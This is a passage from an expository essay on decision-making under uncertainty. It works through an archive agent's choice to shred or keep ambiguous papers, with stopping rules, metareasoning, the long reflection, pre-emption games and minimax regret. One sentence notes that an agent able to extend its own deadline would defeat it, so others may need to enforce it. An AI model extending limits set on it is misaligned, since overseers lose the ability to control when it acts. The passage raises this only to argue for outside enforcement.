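| +1 | 0.90 | 7.1 | 6.8 | Shred |
| 0 | 0.70 | 1 | 3.6 | Test |
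| −1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.5 | Test |
| −2 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.9 | Keep |

The two middle values depend on each other, since the agent can move back and forth between those rows. At a credence of 0.70, the next result is "content" with probability 0.62, and at 0.37 with probability 0.42. Writing $V_0$ and $V_{-1}$ for the two values,

$$V_0 = -1 + 0.62 \times 7.10 + 0.38\,V_{-1}, \qquad V_{-1} = -1 + 0.42\,V_0.$$

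The solution is $V_0 \approx 3.6$ and $V_{-1} \approx 0.5$. The agent gains 2.6 over shredding immediately and runs only 1.6 tests on average. Deciding the number of tests in advance works less well. Committing to one test is worth 3.4, but committing to two or three is worth only about 2.6, because the agent often runs tests whose results it no longer needs.

If originals count, the agent still shreds them 24% of the time under the best rule. The rule cuts the overall chance of wrongly shredding them from 30% to 7%, and lowering it further would not be worth the extra testing.

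With these payoffs, an agent should keep testing while its credence is between about 0.30 and 0.87, whatever credence it started with. The upper boundary would move closer to certainty if each test reduced the payoff by less or if the possible mistake were worse.

### Looking one test ahead

A simpler rule is to test again only if one more test, followed by an immediate decision, has positive expected value after subtracting the 1 unit that testing uses up. This rule stops too early at a credence of 0.37. A content result would only bring the agent back to 0.70, where shredding is worth 1, so under this rule the test is worth 0.42 × 1 − 1 = −0.58. But at 0.70 the agent could test again instead of shredding, which makes its position there worth 3.6. The test is therefore worth 0.42 × 3.6 − 1, or about 0.5.

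An agent that uses a one-step rule, looking only one test ahead, keeps testing only when its credence is between 0.42 and 0.83, a range that lies inside the correct one. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that whenever the one-step rule recommends continuing, the best rule does too. The best rule can also recommend continuing when the one-step rule says to stop, because changing a decision often takes more than one piece of evidence.

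They also prove that the expected number of tests under the best rule is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a test. For the archive this limit is 6. The actual number has no limit, because an originals result followed by a content result returns the agent to where it began. That happens 16% of the time, so the agent has about one chance in 10,000 of still being undecided after ten tests.

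In other problems, the number of tests has a fixed limit. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an option with a known success rate $\lambda$ and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If success is worth 1 and each simulated trial subtracts $c$ from the payoff, the best rule never runs more than $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ trials, which is 22 when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.01. Each trial changes the estimated rate less than the one before, so eventually no single result is worth $c$. The archive has no such limit because the hundredth result shifts the odds as much as the first.

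### When the test or the list of readings is wrong

These figures, like the earlier ones for a single test, assume that the agent knows how accurate its tests are. If it is instead equally likely to have a perfect test or one that is right only 60% of the time, the average accuracy is still 80%, and the first result changes its credence by the same amount as before. But after an originals result, the agent should now stop and keep the papers. A content result on a second test would show that it has the 60% test, and its credence would return to 0.70 with no test worth running.

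The tests may also share a source of error. If three archivists learned the meaning of "record" from the same teacher, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than one answer. An agent that treated their answers as independent would reach a credence of 0.993 in the content reading when the evidence justified only 0.90. With a loss of 20 at stake, it should shred at either credence. If the loss were 200, it should shred only above 0.95, and its false confidence would leave it 10 worse off on average.

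Wald's test also chooses between two hypotheses even when both are false. Suppose the designers used "record" to mean entries in the catalogue, a reading the agent has not considered, and each test is equally likely to favour content or originals. The lead then moves at random until it reaches +1 or −2. In two thirds of cases, the agent shreds the papers with a credence of 0.90 in a wrong reading.

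A long series of inconclusive results can be a warning that neither reading is right. If the results are random, an agent is about nine times as likely to be undecided after ten tests as it would be if one of its readings were right. An agent still undecided at that point should look for a third reading before running an eleventh test. The warning is not reliable, though, because random results usually lead the agent to settle on one of its readings quickly.

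### The cost of working out when to stop

Like running a test, thinking about a choice uses resources and may improve the decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this trade-off, called rational metareasoning, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and continues optimally, minus a penalty for the resources it uses. When no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to language models, which can reason more or less about a problem.

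Thinking usually differs from the trials in a "bandit" problem, where each trial is a real act with real consequences. Hay and colleagues point out that methods designed for bandits avoid options that look bad and include no rule for stopping. An agent only simulating its options can examine a dangerous one closely without harm. But *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies metareasoning to agents that operate software, notes that a tool may return information and carry out an action in the same step. An agent that treats such a tool as a way of thinking could do something irreversible while still deciding.

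An agent also can't always rank lines of inquiry on their own merits, because what to investigate can depend on what the agent would otherwise do. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Finding out the true value of either uncertain option lowers the agent's total utility by 0.2. If the known option is worth 0, the agent should investigate the first option. If it is worth 1, the agent should start with the second.

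Finding the best sequence of computations is usually intractable. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect metareasoning would probably do worse than none in many settings, because an agent that works directly on the problem reaches the same solution with less computation. A moderate amount of metareasoning can do better than either, and in practice researchers often use the one-step rule as an approximation.

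In the archive, the one-step rule earns 3.4 and the best rule 3.6. If working out the best rule would lose the agent more than 0.2, it should use the simpler one. But it can't know the difference without doing that calculation, so it has to guess or rely on experience with similar problems.

### Deliberating about deliberation

More thought could improve that guess, and the agent could then ask whether the extra thought was worthwhile. Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that people in daily life stop at some finite level. The philosophical problem is to explain what makes it rational to stop there.

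A related regress concerns decision rules. An agent unsure of its values needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty, such as maximising expected value, but it may doubt that rule too. If it then needs another rule for choosing between rules, it may doubt that one as well.

Philip Trammell showed in 2021 that these doubts can sometimes settle themselves. Suppose the archive agent must decide now, with no more tests, and gives equal credence to two rules. One rates an act by its expected value. The other is more cautious and takes the average of the expected value and the worst case. The first rates shredding at 1 and the second at (1 − 20)/2 = −9.5. To deal with its doubt about the rules, the agent applies both of them again, this time to those two ratings, and keeps going:

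| Level | Expected-value rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −9.5 |
| 2 | −4.25 | −6.88 |
| 3 | −5.56 | −6.22 |
| Limit | −6 | −6 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both ratings approach −6. The agent should keep the papers, even though it never decides which rule is right.

In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney argues that the conditions for such a result are too strong. They require the agent to consider only finitely many rules at each level, and each rule to rate every act on a common numerical scale. Each rule must also compromise, meaning its rating of an act falls strictly between the highest and lowest ratings from the level below. Many familiar rules don't meet these conditions. For instance, "Follow the theory you find most probable" does not compromise.

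A rule that gives the same rating at every level can determine the final result, even if the agent has little credence in it. Suppose the agent has a 1% credence, at every level, in judging acts only by their worst case. That rule always rates shredding at −20, and the expected-value rule's rating moves slightly closer to −20 at each level until the two converge. If the agent also has some credence in judging acts only by their best case, the ratings never converge to a single value.

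Tarsney's own solution is to stop the regress early. If a rule applied only to agents who were certain of it, or who had a higher rule for handling their doubts, an agent with doubts at every level could never rationally do anything. He considers this unacceptable even for an agent with unlimited reasoning power, so he concludes that at least one rule must apply whether or not the agent accepts it. He proposes the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which weights an act's merits under each view by the agent's credence in that view. He motivates this by arguing that practical rationality means responding well to one's beliefs about what there is reason to do, and that doubts about rationality itself are not beliefs of that kind.

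The choice of stopping point affects the decision. Under Tarsney's rule, shredding is worth 1, so the agent shreds. If the agent follows its doubts about risk through every level, shredding is worth −6, so it keeps the papers. Tarsney has a good argument that the regress must stop somewhere, but someone who thinks irreversible losses deserve extra weight will want that concern included before the regress stops.

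In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) finds a similar problem for designers of AI systems and argues that existing strategies for choosing a stopping point are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. A designer who leaves the choice to the agent has still made a decision, because the agent will start with some way of choosing.

### Endless delay

If each test uses time or other resources and the agent's model is correct, an agent following the best rule is certain to stop testing eventually. An agent can still delay forever if it misjudges what it is waiting for.

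Suppose the archive has written to the designers, whose reply would settle the matter. The agent believes there is a one in four chance of a reply in each period. Waiting for it is then worth

$$V = -1 + 0.25 \times 7 + 0.75\,V, \qquad \text{so } V = 3,$$

compared with 1 for shredding now. After ten periods of silence the agent has lost 10, as much as it could have gained from shredding, yet the same calculation still puts the value of waiting at 3. The agent is right to disregard the 10, since nothing it does now will recover that loss. Its mistake is to ignore what the silence shows about the chance of a reply.

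A better model would allow for the possibility that nobody will ever reply. If the agent gives this a 50% credence, and otherwise expects a reply with probability one half in each period, the chance of a reply in the first period is still one in four. After one silent period the chance falls to one in six, where waiting only breaks even, and after two it falls to one in ten, so the agent waits one period and then shreds.

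Delay can also seem harmless because each day's loss is small. If the archive loses 0.01 units of value to mould each day and its accounts round to the nearest whole number, each one-day delay is recorded as no loss, but a thousand of them add up to a loss of 10.

When waiting has no downside, there may be no best time to stop deliberating. Suppose acting after $n$ periods of thought is worth $10(1 - 2^{-n})$, which is 5 after one period, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three. Another period always improves the result, so an agent that decides each period whether to keep thinking never acts and gets 0. Any fixed deadline of one or more periods would do better.

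A deadline can have little effect on the value of an agent's position where stopping is already worthwhile. If the archive agent may run at most three tests, its position is worth 3.56 instead of 3.60. The limit also affects what the agent should do before reaching it. At a credence of 0.37 with only one test left, it should keep the papers, because it could no longer follow up an encouraging result. Hay and colleagues note that an agent can account for a deadline or budget by including the time or money already spent in its description of the state. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) studies this problem in robots that must finish all their planning by a set time. The usual way of valuing a computation does not apply there, because each computation uses time that the others need.

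An agent could also require a stronger reason for each further delay. A deadline has this effect in the archive calculation. With plenty of tests left, the agent should keep testing while its credence is between 0.30 and 0.87, but with one left, only while it is between 0.42 and 0.83. With none left, it has to shred the papers if its credence is above two thirds and keep them if it is below. Some clinical trials similarly require very strong evidence to stop at the first check and less at each later one, which guards against stopping early because of a chance result.

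Committing to part of a decision can reduce the loss from delaying the rest. Suppose shredding a fifth of the papers would free the most urgently needed space, so that waiting for each test would lose 0.1 in value instead of 1. Shredding that fifth now is worth 0.2 on average. A single test on the whole collection is worth 4.4 before subtracting the loss from waiting, so one on the remaining four fifths is worth 0.8 × 4.4 − 0.1 = 3.42. The total of 3.62 already slightly exceeds the value of the best rule for the whole collection, and each further test would lose only 0.1. The agent should begin with papers that matter least under both readings, such as duplicates.

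None of these devices helps if the agent can extend its own deadline whenever it arrives, so someone else may need the authority to enforce the deadline.

### The long reflection

The same problem arises for humanity as a whole. *Long reflection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposal by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, among others. Under this proposal, humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to a low level, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before beginning vast projects that may be irreversible, such as settling space. Ord suggests centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned perhaps a million years.

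The argument for such a long delay is that people may lose little by waiting compared with what is at stake. Ord points out that settling other galaxies would take millions of years anyway, and he expects life and progress in most areas to continue in the meantime. He thinks people need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they want before each bold and potentially irreversible act, but they don't need a complete theory of value before they do anything. This gives every such act its own stopping rule, so people could settle some questions long before others.

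The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Over a few decades, many small local choices add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or asteroid impacts, and he thinks it would amount to a world government. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so his objection is stronger against a general halt than against Ord's rule. Even under that rule, though, someone would have to decide which changes counted as bold and irreversible.

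*Long reflection* reports another criticism, that nearly eliminating the risk of catastrophe would probably require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected. If so, humanity can't secure its safety first and reflect afterwards, and has to trade some options for safety along the way.

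Reflection may also fail to improve people's judgement. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are currently bad at philosophy and overestimate their ability, and that the long process of fixing such flaws might fail. This is the problem of unknown test quality on a much larger scale. If the people reflecting share a mistake, thousands of years of discussion could make them more confident in it.

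MacAskill has since introduced the idea of "viatopia", which *Why viatopia is important* describes as a state from which society can steer itself towards outcomes close to the best. The idea shifts attention from how long people should think to whether they are in a good position to think and act on their conclusions. A society could lose that position by waiting as well as by acting.

Hanson's most serious objection is that the long reflection might never end. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so. A reply in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* argues that the disagreement is about values, because Hanson is not trying to make the future good by present human standards. That may explain why the proposal does not appeal to him, but the danger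 of a permanent veto does not depend on his values.

The voting rule can greatly affect whether the reflection ends. Suppose twenty groups must decide whether it is over, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing that it is. A unanimous vote would pass only 12% of the time, while a two-thirds vote would almost always pass. But Hanson expects attitudes to shift together, and if most people had come to prefer the pause, no voting rule would end it.

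With an expiry date, the pause would end unless a large majority voted to renew it. A small group could no longer prolong the pause, but it could end it too soon by blocking renewal. Ending too soon might be the worse mistake, because the acts that followed could be permanent, while people who had waited too long could still act. Ord's separate thresholds reduce both risks. People could let restrictions on recoverable projects expire but require a large majority to approve each permanent project. Regular votes would stop anyone from keeping a proposal off the agenda.

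Those who run the reflection should not decide alone when it ends, because they may have an interest in prolonging it. Nor should those waiting to carry out the projects, who have an interest in ending it.

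## The cost of waiting while others act

The archive agent gained by waiting because the papers would still be there when it learned what "record" meant, and because it would still be the one to decide. Neither is certain if others can act in the meantime.

Suppose the building's owner also wants the basement and might clear it, with nothing scanned, before the agent has its answer. The agent's credences are still 0.7 for content and 0.3 for originals, and losing the originals still costs 20 if they count. Let losing the content cost 10 if content counts. A clearance would then cost 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 on average. If the owner clears the basement with probability $r$, waiting is worth

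$$-1 + 7(1-r) - 13r = 6 - 20r.$$

The agent could also move the papers out of the owner's reach by signing the long lease, which costs 8 and leaves it with −1.

| Chance that the owner clears the basement | Scan and shred now | Wait | Sign the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −4 | −1 |

Waiting is the best choice if the chance is below 25% and the worst if it is above 35%, although the agent's uncertainty about its goal is the same throughout.

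### Pre-emption

In economics, a real option is the opportunity to make an irreversible investment at a time of one's choosing. Weeds (2002) argues in *Real Options and Game Theory* that the usual way of valuing these options works only if the firm can delay, and that rivals often make delay impossible. An oil lease expires on a known date whatever its holder does, but a firm doesn't know when a rival will act, and its own actions may affect the timing.

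The project in Traeger's example costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0 with equal probability. If next period's payoffs count for 90% of present ones, a firm on its own can expect to gain 1 by starting now or 1.35 by waiting to learn the payoff first. In a competitive version, two firms want the project but only one can have it. If both try to start in the same period, a coin toss decides who gets it, and the loser pays nothing. The table shows one firm's expected gain.

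| | The other firm starts now | The other firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.675 |

Starting now is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both start. Each gets 0.5, but would have got 0.675 if both had waited. Acting early to stop a rival from acting first is called pre-emption.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied this kind of race in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. If going first is more profitable than going second, each firm wants to move slightly before the other. With two firms, this continues until the leader does no better than the follower. But they found that both firms may adopt late if the gain from pre-emption is small enough. In the example, if the first firm to start could keep only 60% of the project's value because the other could copy it, starting early would be worth 0.6, less than the 0.675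 from waiting. Neither firm would then have a reason to move first while the other waited.

Grenadier (2000), in *Option Exercise Games*, criticised the standard models for treating each firm's timing in isolation. Property developers, for example, build much earlier when they fear a rival will build first. Grenadier (2002) found that competition removes most of the value of waiting and leads firms to invest in projects that barely break even.

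Weeds calculated the loss for a research project that costs the firm an unrecoverable 100. The project only just breaks even if the firm starts now, so all its value comes from being able to wait. The table compares one firm that holds two such opportunities with two rivals that hold one each.

| Conditions | Value to a single firm | Combined value to two rivals | What the rivals do |
|---|---|---|---|
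| Starting case | 40 | 12 | One pre-empts the other |
| Research succeeds twice as fast | 40 | 5 | One pre-empts the other |
| Research succeeds five times as fast | 40 | 1 | One pre-empts the other |
| Returns are more uncertain | 51 | 47 | Both delay |

In the last row, waiting is valuable enough that neither firm wants to start the race. A firm may also hold back because its rival would respond at once. Weeds compares this to distance runners, who stay in a pack until near the finish because anyone who sprints early will make the others speed up. An agent that worries about being pre-empted therefore needs to predict how others would respond to its move.

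Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, tested the theory on 72 students. Each student watched the value of an investment rise and fall and could take it at any time before it expired, for a private cost between 50 and 80. Students playing alone invested at a median value of about 80 in one version of the task and 87 in another, where waiting was worth more. In groups of three, where only the first to invest earned anything, the median was about 66 or 67 in both versions. As predicted, making waiting more valuable had no detectable effect once rivals could take the investment. The students mostly invested too early even when alone, so rivalry was not the only reason they invested early.

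Rivalry can also make everyone wait too long. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) considers two firms that may enter a new market. The second to enter pays less because it can learn from the first, so each hopes the other will go first. In one equilibrium, each firm enters at a random time. Its rate of entry is the yearly income it forgoes by staying out, divided by the amount the second firm saves. If a firm forgoes a steady 2 a year and going second saves 20, each enters at a rate of 10% a year, and the first entry takes five years on average. Two archives could delay in the same way if each waited for the other to pay for research into what "record" meant.

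### Four costs of delay

Forgone benefits usually build up gradually. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, gives the example of recruiting people to work on an urgent problem. Each year of delay loses a year of work they could have done while it still mattered. An agent can often estimate this kind of loss, as the archive does when it counts 1 for each period the papers stay in place.

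Some options expire by themselves. A patent runs out after a fixed time, and a government may finish reviewing a policy before anyone has advised it. If the agent knows the date, it can plan its inquiry around that date. Otherwise, it has to allow for the chance that each further delay will be too long.

Other people's irreversible acts, such as the owner's clearance, are harder to predict, but the agent may be able to influence them.

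The agent may also lose the influence it needs to use what it learns. Suppose that with probability $l$ a new manager takes over the archive, then scans and shreds the papers whatever the agent has found. Waiting is then worth

$$-1 + 7(1-l) + l = 6 - 6l,$$

which is still better than shredding now unless $l$ is above five sixths. The new manager does less damage than the owner because the scans survive, so the agent loses only the benefit of learning. The loss would be larger if the manager kept no scans.

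### How long a delay can be worthwhile

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay, depending on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support about $10^{23}$ biological humans. By that estimate, each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

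Bostrom argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay in settling them loses only a small share of the total. If people could use the galaxies' resources for a billion years, for example, cutting the risk that settlement never happens by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

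Speed matters more if morality is mainly about people who already exist, because they would die during a long delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this view to AI that far exceeds human abilities. He expects that such AI could greatly extend people's lives if it did not kill them. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where the patient can wait for a safer operation but may die first.

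A simplified version of his model shows the trade-off. Let $m$ be the yearly death rate without the technology, $P$ the risk of catastrophe at launch, and $g$ the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. If people care only about surviving until a successful launch, they should wait as long as the gain from further research, $gP$, is larger than the loss from further deaths, $m(1-P)$. They should therefore launch once the risk has fallen to

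$$P = \frac{m}{m+g}.$$

With a death rate of 2.5% and an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is about nine years if the risk falls at a rate of 10% a year. If it falls at 50% a year, the best delay is about five years, because the risk is soon low enough that further waiting isn't worthwhile. If it falls at only 2% a year, launching at once is best, because waiting reduces the risk too slowly to be worthwhile.

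Bostrom's fuller models also count the length and quality of people's lives. In these models, the best wait is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so in many versions it is best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years. If researchers can test the system, they should launch sooner after it passes and later after it fails, a stopping rule like the archive's.

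These results make it hard for an agent that is unsure of its values to judge how much it would lose by waiting. A delay of a million years could matter little on one view of value and be disastrous on the other. The agent can't calculate the loss without weighing the two views, even though it may be waiting to find out which is right.

### When any member of a group can act

The possibility that others will act is sometimes a reason for restraint. In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel discuss what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. This problem arises when any member of a group can make a decision for everyone. For example, one person can spoil a surprise party by telling the guest of honour.

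Suppose any one of several archivists can shred a set of papers, and shredding them would be a mistake. If each archivist independently has a 10% chance of judging it to be right, the chance that at least one will shred the papers is 41% with five archivists and 88% with twenty. An archivist who favours shredding should therefore take it as a warning if colleagues with the same evidence have left the papers alone.

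Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which members of a group deliberate together or defer to the group instead of acting alone against its wishes. This principle does not always favour waiting, because when any member can veto an offer, one overcautious person can decide for the whole group.

Pre-emption and the unilateralist's curse both arise because others can act, but they call for different responses. A firm that pre-empts its rival gets a project it would otherwise have lost. An archivist gains nothing by shredding papers before a colleague does, because the papers are gone either way.

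Restraint also has to last. Schubert and Garfinkel point out that a group with repeated chances to take an irreversible step will almost certainly take it eventually, unless the probability keeps falling towards zero. If the probability stays at 2% a year, the chance of taking the step within a century is 87%.

### Who will hold the option

The people who inherit an open option may not use it well. One argument for reducing the risk of human extinction is that our descendants will know more than we do. They could still decide not to settle space, for instance, while extinction would leave nobody to decide.

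*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several replies to that argument. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that only successors with fairly good values would refuse for moral reasons to settle space, and that such successors would probably settle it in a fairly good way. They expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use the option to refuse. Lukas Gloor adds that the greatest danger is that events will pass a point of no return before careful and compassionate people have control. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that distant settlements might be unable to coordinate even if they wanted to change course.

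Suppose, for example, that settling space has an 80% chance of being worth 4, a 10% chance of being worth −5 and a 10% chance of being worth −35. Settling it regardless has an expected value of 3.2 − 0.5 − 3.5 = −0.8. If our successors always refused when the result would be bad, leaving the decision to them would have an expected value of 3.2, which is 4 more than settling regardless.

Now suppose that careful people run the futures worth −5 and refuse 90% of the time, while those who run the futures worth −35 refuse only 2% of the time. The option then adds just 0.45 + 0.07 = 0.52, and leaving the decision to our successors is worth −0.28. If the average refusal rate of 46% applied equally to both kinds of bad future, the option would add 1.84.

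How much these replies weaken the argument depends on how often bad outcomes coincide with bad decision-makers, which nobody has measured. Gloor accepts that option value still gives some reason to reduce extinction risk. Some danger would remain even after long reflection, and our descendants might learn something that changes which dangers matter most. The post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, but does not recommend increasing the risk of extinction.

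A commenter on the post notes that the replies also apply less to someone who keeps an option open for their own later use, but warns that people can lose their ideals or become selfish while they wait.

### Would the same reasoning have delayed the industrial revolution?

Option value also appears in arguments for delaying AI. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread on the same forum, emre kaplan wrote in 2024 that AI would very likely change the world irreversibly. kaplan argued that because people are still learning about AI, taking more time before training the most powerful systems would reduce the chance of the world ending up permanently in a mediocre state. Matthew Barnett replied that every act is irreversible in some sense, so the argument amounts to delaying large changes in general. He thought the same rule would have delayed the industrial revolution and much social and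 moral progress.

Another participant, Michael_PJ, answered that people at the time could not have used anything they might have learned by delaying industrialisation. If they could have, delay might have been right, and the good outcome does not show that caution would have been unreasonable beforehand. This fits the two-period model, in which waiting has quasi-option value only if the agent can learn something and act on it.

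In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) writes that he knows of no historical case in which general caution about a momentous change clearly proved right. He argues that planes, elevators and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and that caution across a whole society usually requires coercion. He would accept a year's delay to AI if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one point. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die in that decade whom faster medical progress might have saved.

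Learning from use works when people can recover from the failures. A plane crash is irreversible for those on board, but engineers can still improve the next plane. If the first serious failure would be final, people learn too late to fix it, as when an archive shreds all its records and only then finds out from complaints which ones were needed. A commenter called titotal replied to Barnett that people find it harder to adapt when change is very fast, which favours a gradual pace even if they can learn only by using a technology.

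Barnett's objection is strong against a rule of delaying every large change, but weaker against delaying a particular act when it is hard to undo and someone is learning about it. He would accept some delays himself, so much of the disagreement is about how much safety a delay would gain.

### Protecting the option

If the two firms in the pre-emption example could commit to waiting, each would get 0.675 instead of 0.5. A promise alone would not be enough, because a firm that broke it while the other waited would get 1. To deter cheating, the expected penalty must exceed the gain of 0.325. If the firms detect only half of all cheating, the penalty must exceed 0.65.

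An agreement also has to cover everyone who could close the option. Bostrom warns that restraint can move work to less scrupulous developers, and that parties to an agreement may continue the work in secret. When everyone is waiting for someone else to go first, Weeds suggests joint research and common standards bodies, through which the parties can share the cost of moving first.

The archive can keep part of its option open without anyone's agreement by scanning the papers now and shredding nothing. If the owner then clears the basement, the content survives and the average loss falls from 13 to 6. If scanning early costs nothing extra, waiting is now worth $6 - 13r$. With a 30% chance that the owner clears the basement, the value of waiting rises from 0 to 2.1, so waiting is again the best choice.

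Partial steps can also provide information, as MichaelA points out, but visible ones can change what others do. Weeds notes that a preliminary investment may prompt a hesitant firm to invest too. That helps if each firm is waiting for the other, but it could start a race if each fears coming second.

The archive could also pay the owner to leave the basement alone for one period. If the papers are scanned and the chance of a clearance is 30%, a reliable promise would raise the value of waiting from 2.1 to 6, so the archive should be willing to pay up to 3.9 for it.

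The agent does not have to control an option to keep it open. It could give other archives copies of the scans, along with its notes on what the designers might have meant. If it lost its influence, others could still use what it had learned. Locking the originals in its own vault would shut out readers and give others who wanted the papers a reason to take them first.

Copies do not help if the people who inherit the originals will choose badly. The archive could guard against this by requiring two curators to agree before anyone shreds an original. If each curator independently approves 10% of unjustified shreddings, both will approve only 1% of them. The rule would also prevent some justified shredding. If each curator independently approves 90% of justified cases, both will approve only 81% of them.

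## Choosing without trusted probabilities: minimax regret and robust satisficing

Most of the calculations so far rely on the archive agent's credence of 0.7 in the content reading, and the agent may have good reason to distrust that number. It has no record of past cases where it interpreted an ambiguous word and later learned what the writer meant, so it can't check how often it is right. The correct reading may also be missing from its list. Giving every reading equal probability doesn't help, because the probabilities then depend on how the agent counts the readings.

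Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases in which people can list the possibilities but can't rank them by likelihood. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines a rule that these analysts recommend. Older rules of the same kind come from statistics.

An agent can reject some options without assigning probabilities to the different readings. One option dominates another if it is at least as good under every reading and better under at least one. Manski (2019) writes in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that almost everyone accepts the advice to avoid dominated options, but that there is no clearly best way to choose among the rest. In the archive example, waiting to learn what "record" meant dominates keeping the papers for good. Waiting is worth 9 and keeping is worth −1 if content counts, and both are worth −1 if originals count. Shredding now is worth 10 if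 content counts and −20 if originals count, so neither shredding nor waiting dominates the other.

### Three rules

Write $u_i(a)$ for the payoff of option $a$ under reading $i$. Maximin, which economists have also applied to endangered species, picks the option whose lowest payoff is highest:

$$\max_a \min_i u_i(a).$$

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested another rule in 1951. The regret of an option under a reading is its shortfall from the best option under that reading, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

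$$\min_a \max_i \bigl[\max_b u_i(b) - u_i(a)\bigr].$$

| | Content counts | Originals count | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, then shred now | 10 | −20 | −20 | 19 |
| Keep the papers for good | −1 | −1 | −1 | 11 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin and minimax regret both allow waiting. Under maximin, waiting ties with keeping the papers for good, and dominance breaks the tie in favor of waiting. Under minimax regret, waiting is clearly the best option, because the most the agent can regret is the loss from the delay.

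The two rules differ more when the agent can't learn the answer for certain. Suppose it can only run a test that is right 80% of the time. Following the result is worth −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7 on average if content counts and −1 − 0.2 × 20 = −5 if originals count. Since −5 is lower than −1, a maximin agent keeps the papers without testing, and it would do the same with any imperfect test. Savage called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" because it can lead someone to ignore any amount of relevant evidence, as quoted in teaching material from cemmap, a research centre in London.

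An agent using minimax regret would run the test, since running it has regrets of only 3 and 4. But the rule accepts tests too easily. The agent would even follow a worthless test that is right half the time, which has regrets of 6 and 10, rather than keep the papers, which has a regret of 11.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend robust satisficing. The agent first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. Suppose the archive agent wants an average payoff of at least 0, and let $p$ be its credence in the content reading. Waiting is worth $10p - 1$, so it meets this requirement whenever $p$ is at least 0.1. Shredding is worth $30p - 20$ and meets it only when $p$ is at least two thirds. Keeping the papers for good never meets it. The agent can therefore justify waiting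 without refining its estimate of 0.7, as long as it is confident that the right credence is not below 0.1.

Yakov Ben-Haim's version of this idea, info-gap theory, starts from a best estimate and measures how far off that estimate can be before the outcome stops being good enough. If the estimate is 0.7, it can be off by 0.6 before waiting stops being good enough, but by only about 0.03 before shredding does.

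### An offer the agent refuses

Now suppose someone offers, today only, to take the archive's papers for pulping and pay for a much better digital collection. Accepting is worth 30 if content counts and −30 if originals count.

| | Largest regret without the offer | Largest regret with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, then shred now | 19 | 20 |
| Keep the papers for good | 11 | 31 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 1 | 21 |
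| Accept the offer | – | 29 |

Under minimax regret, the agent now refuses the offer but shreds the papers. The offer raises the best payoff under the content reading from 10 to 30, which adds 20 to every other option's regret under that reading. Waiting had a regret of 1 there, so its largest regret rises to 21. Shredding had a regret of 0 there, so its largest regret rises only from 19 under the originals reading to 20 under the content reading.

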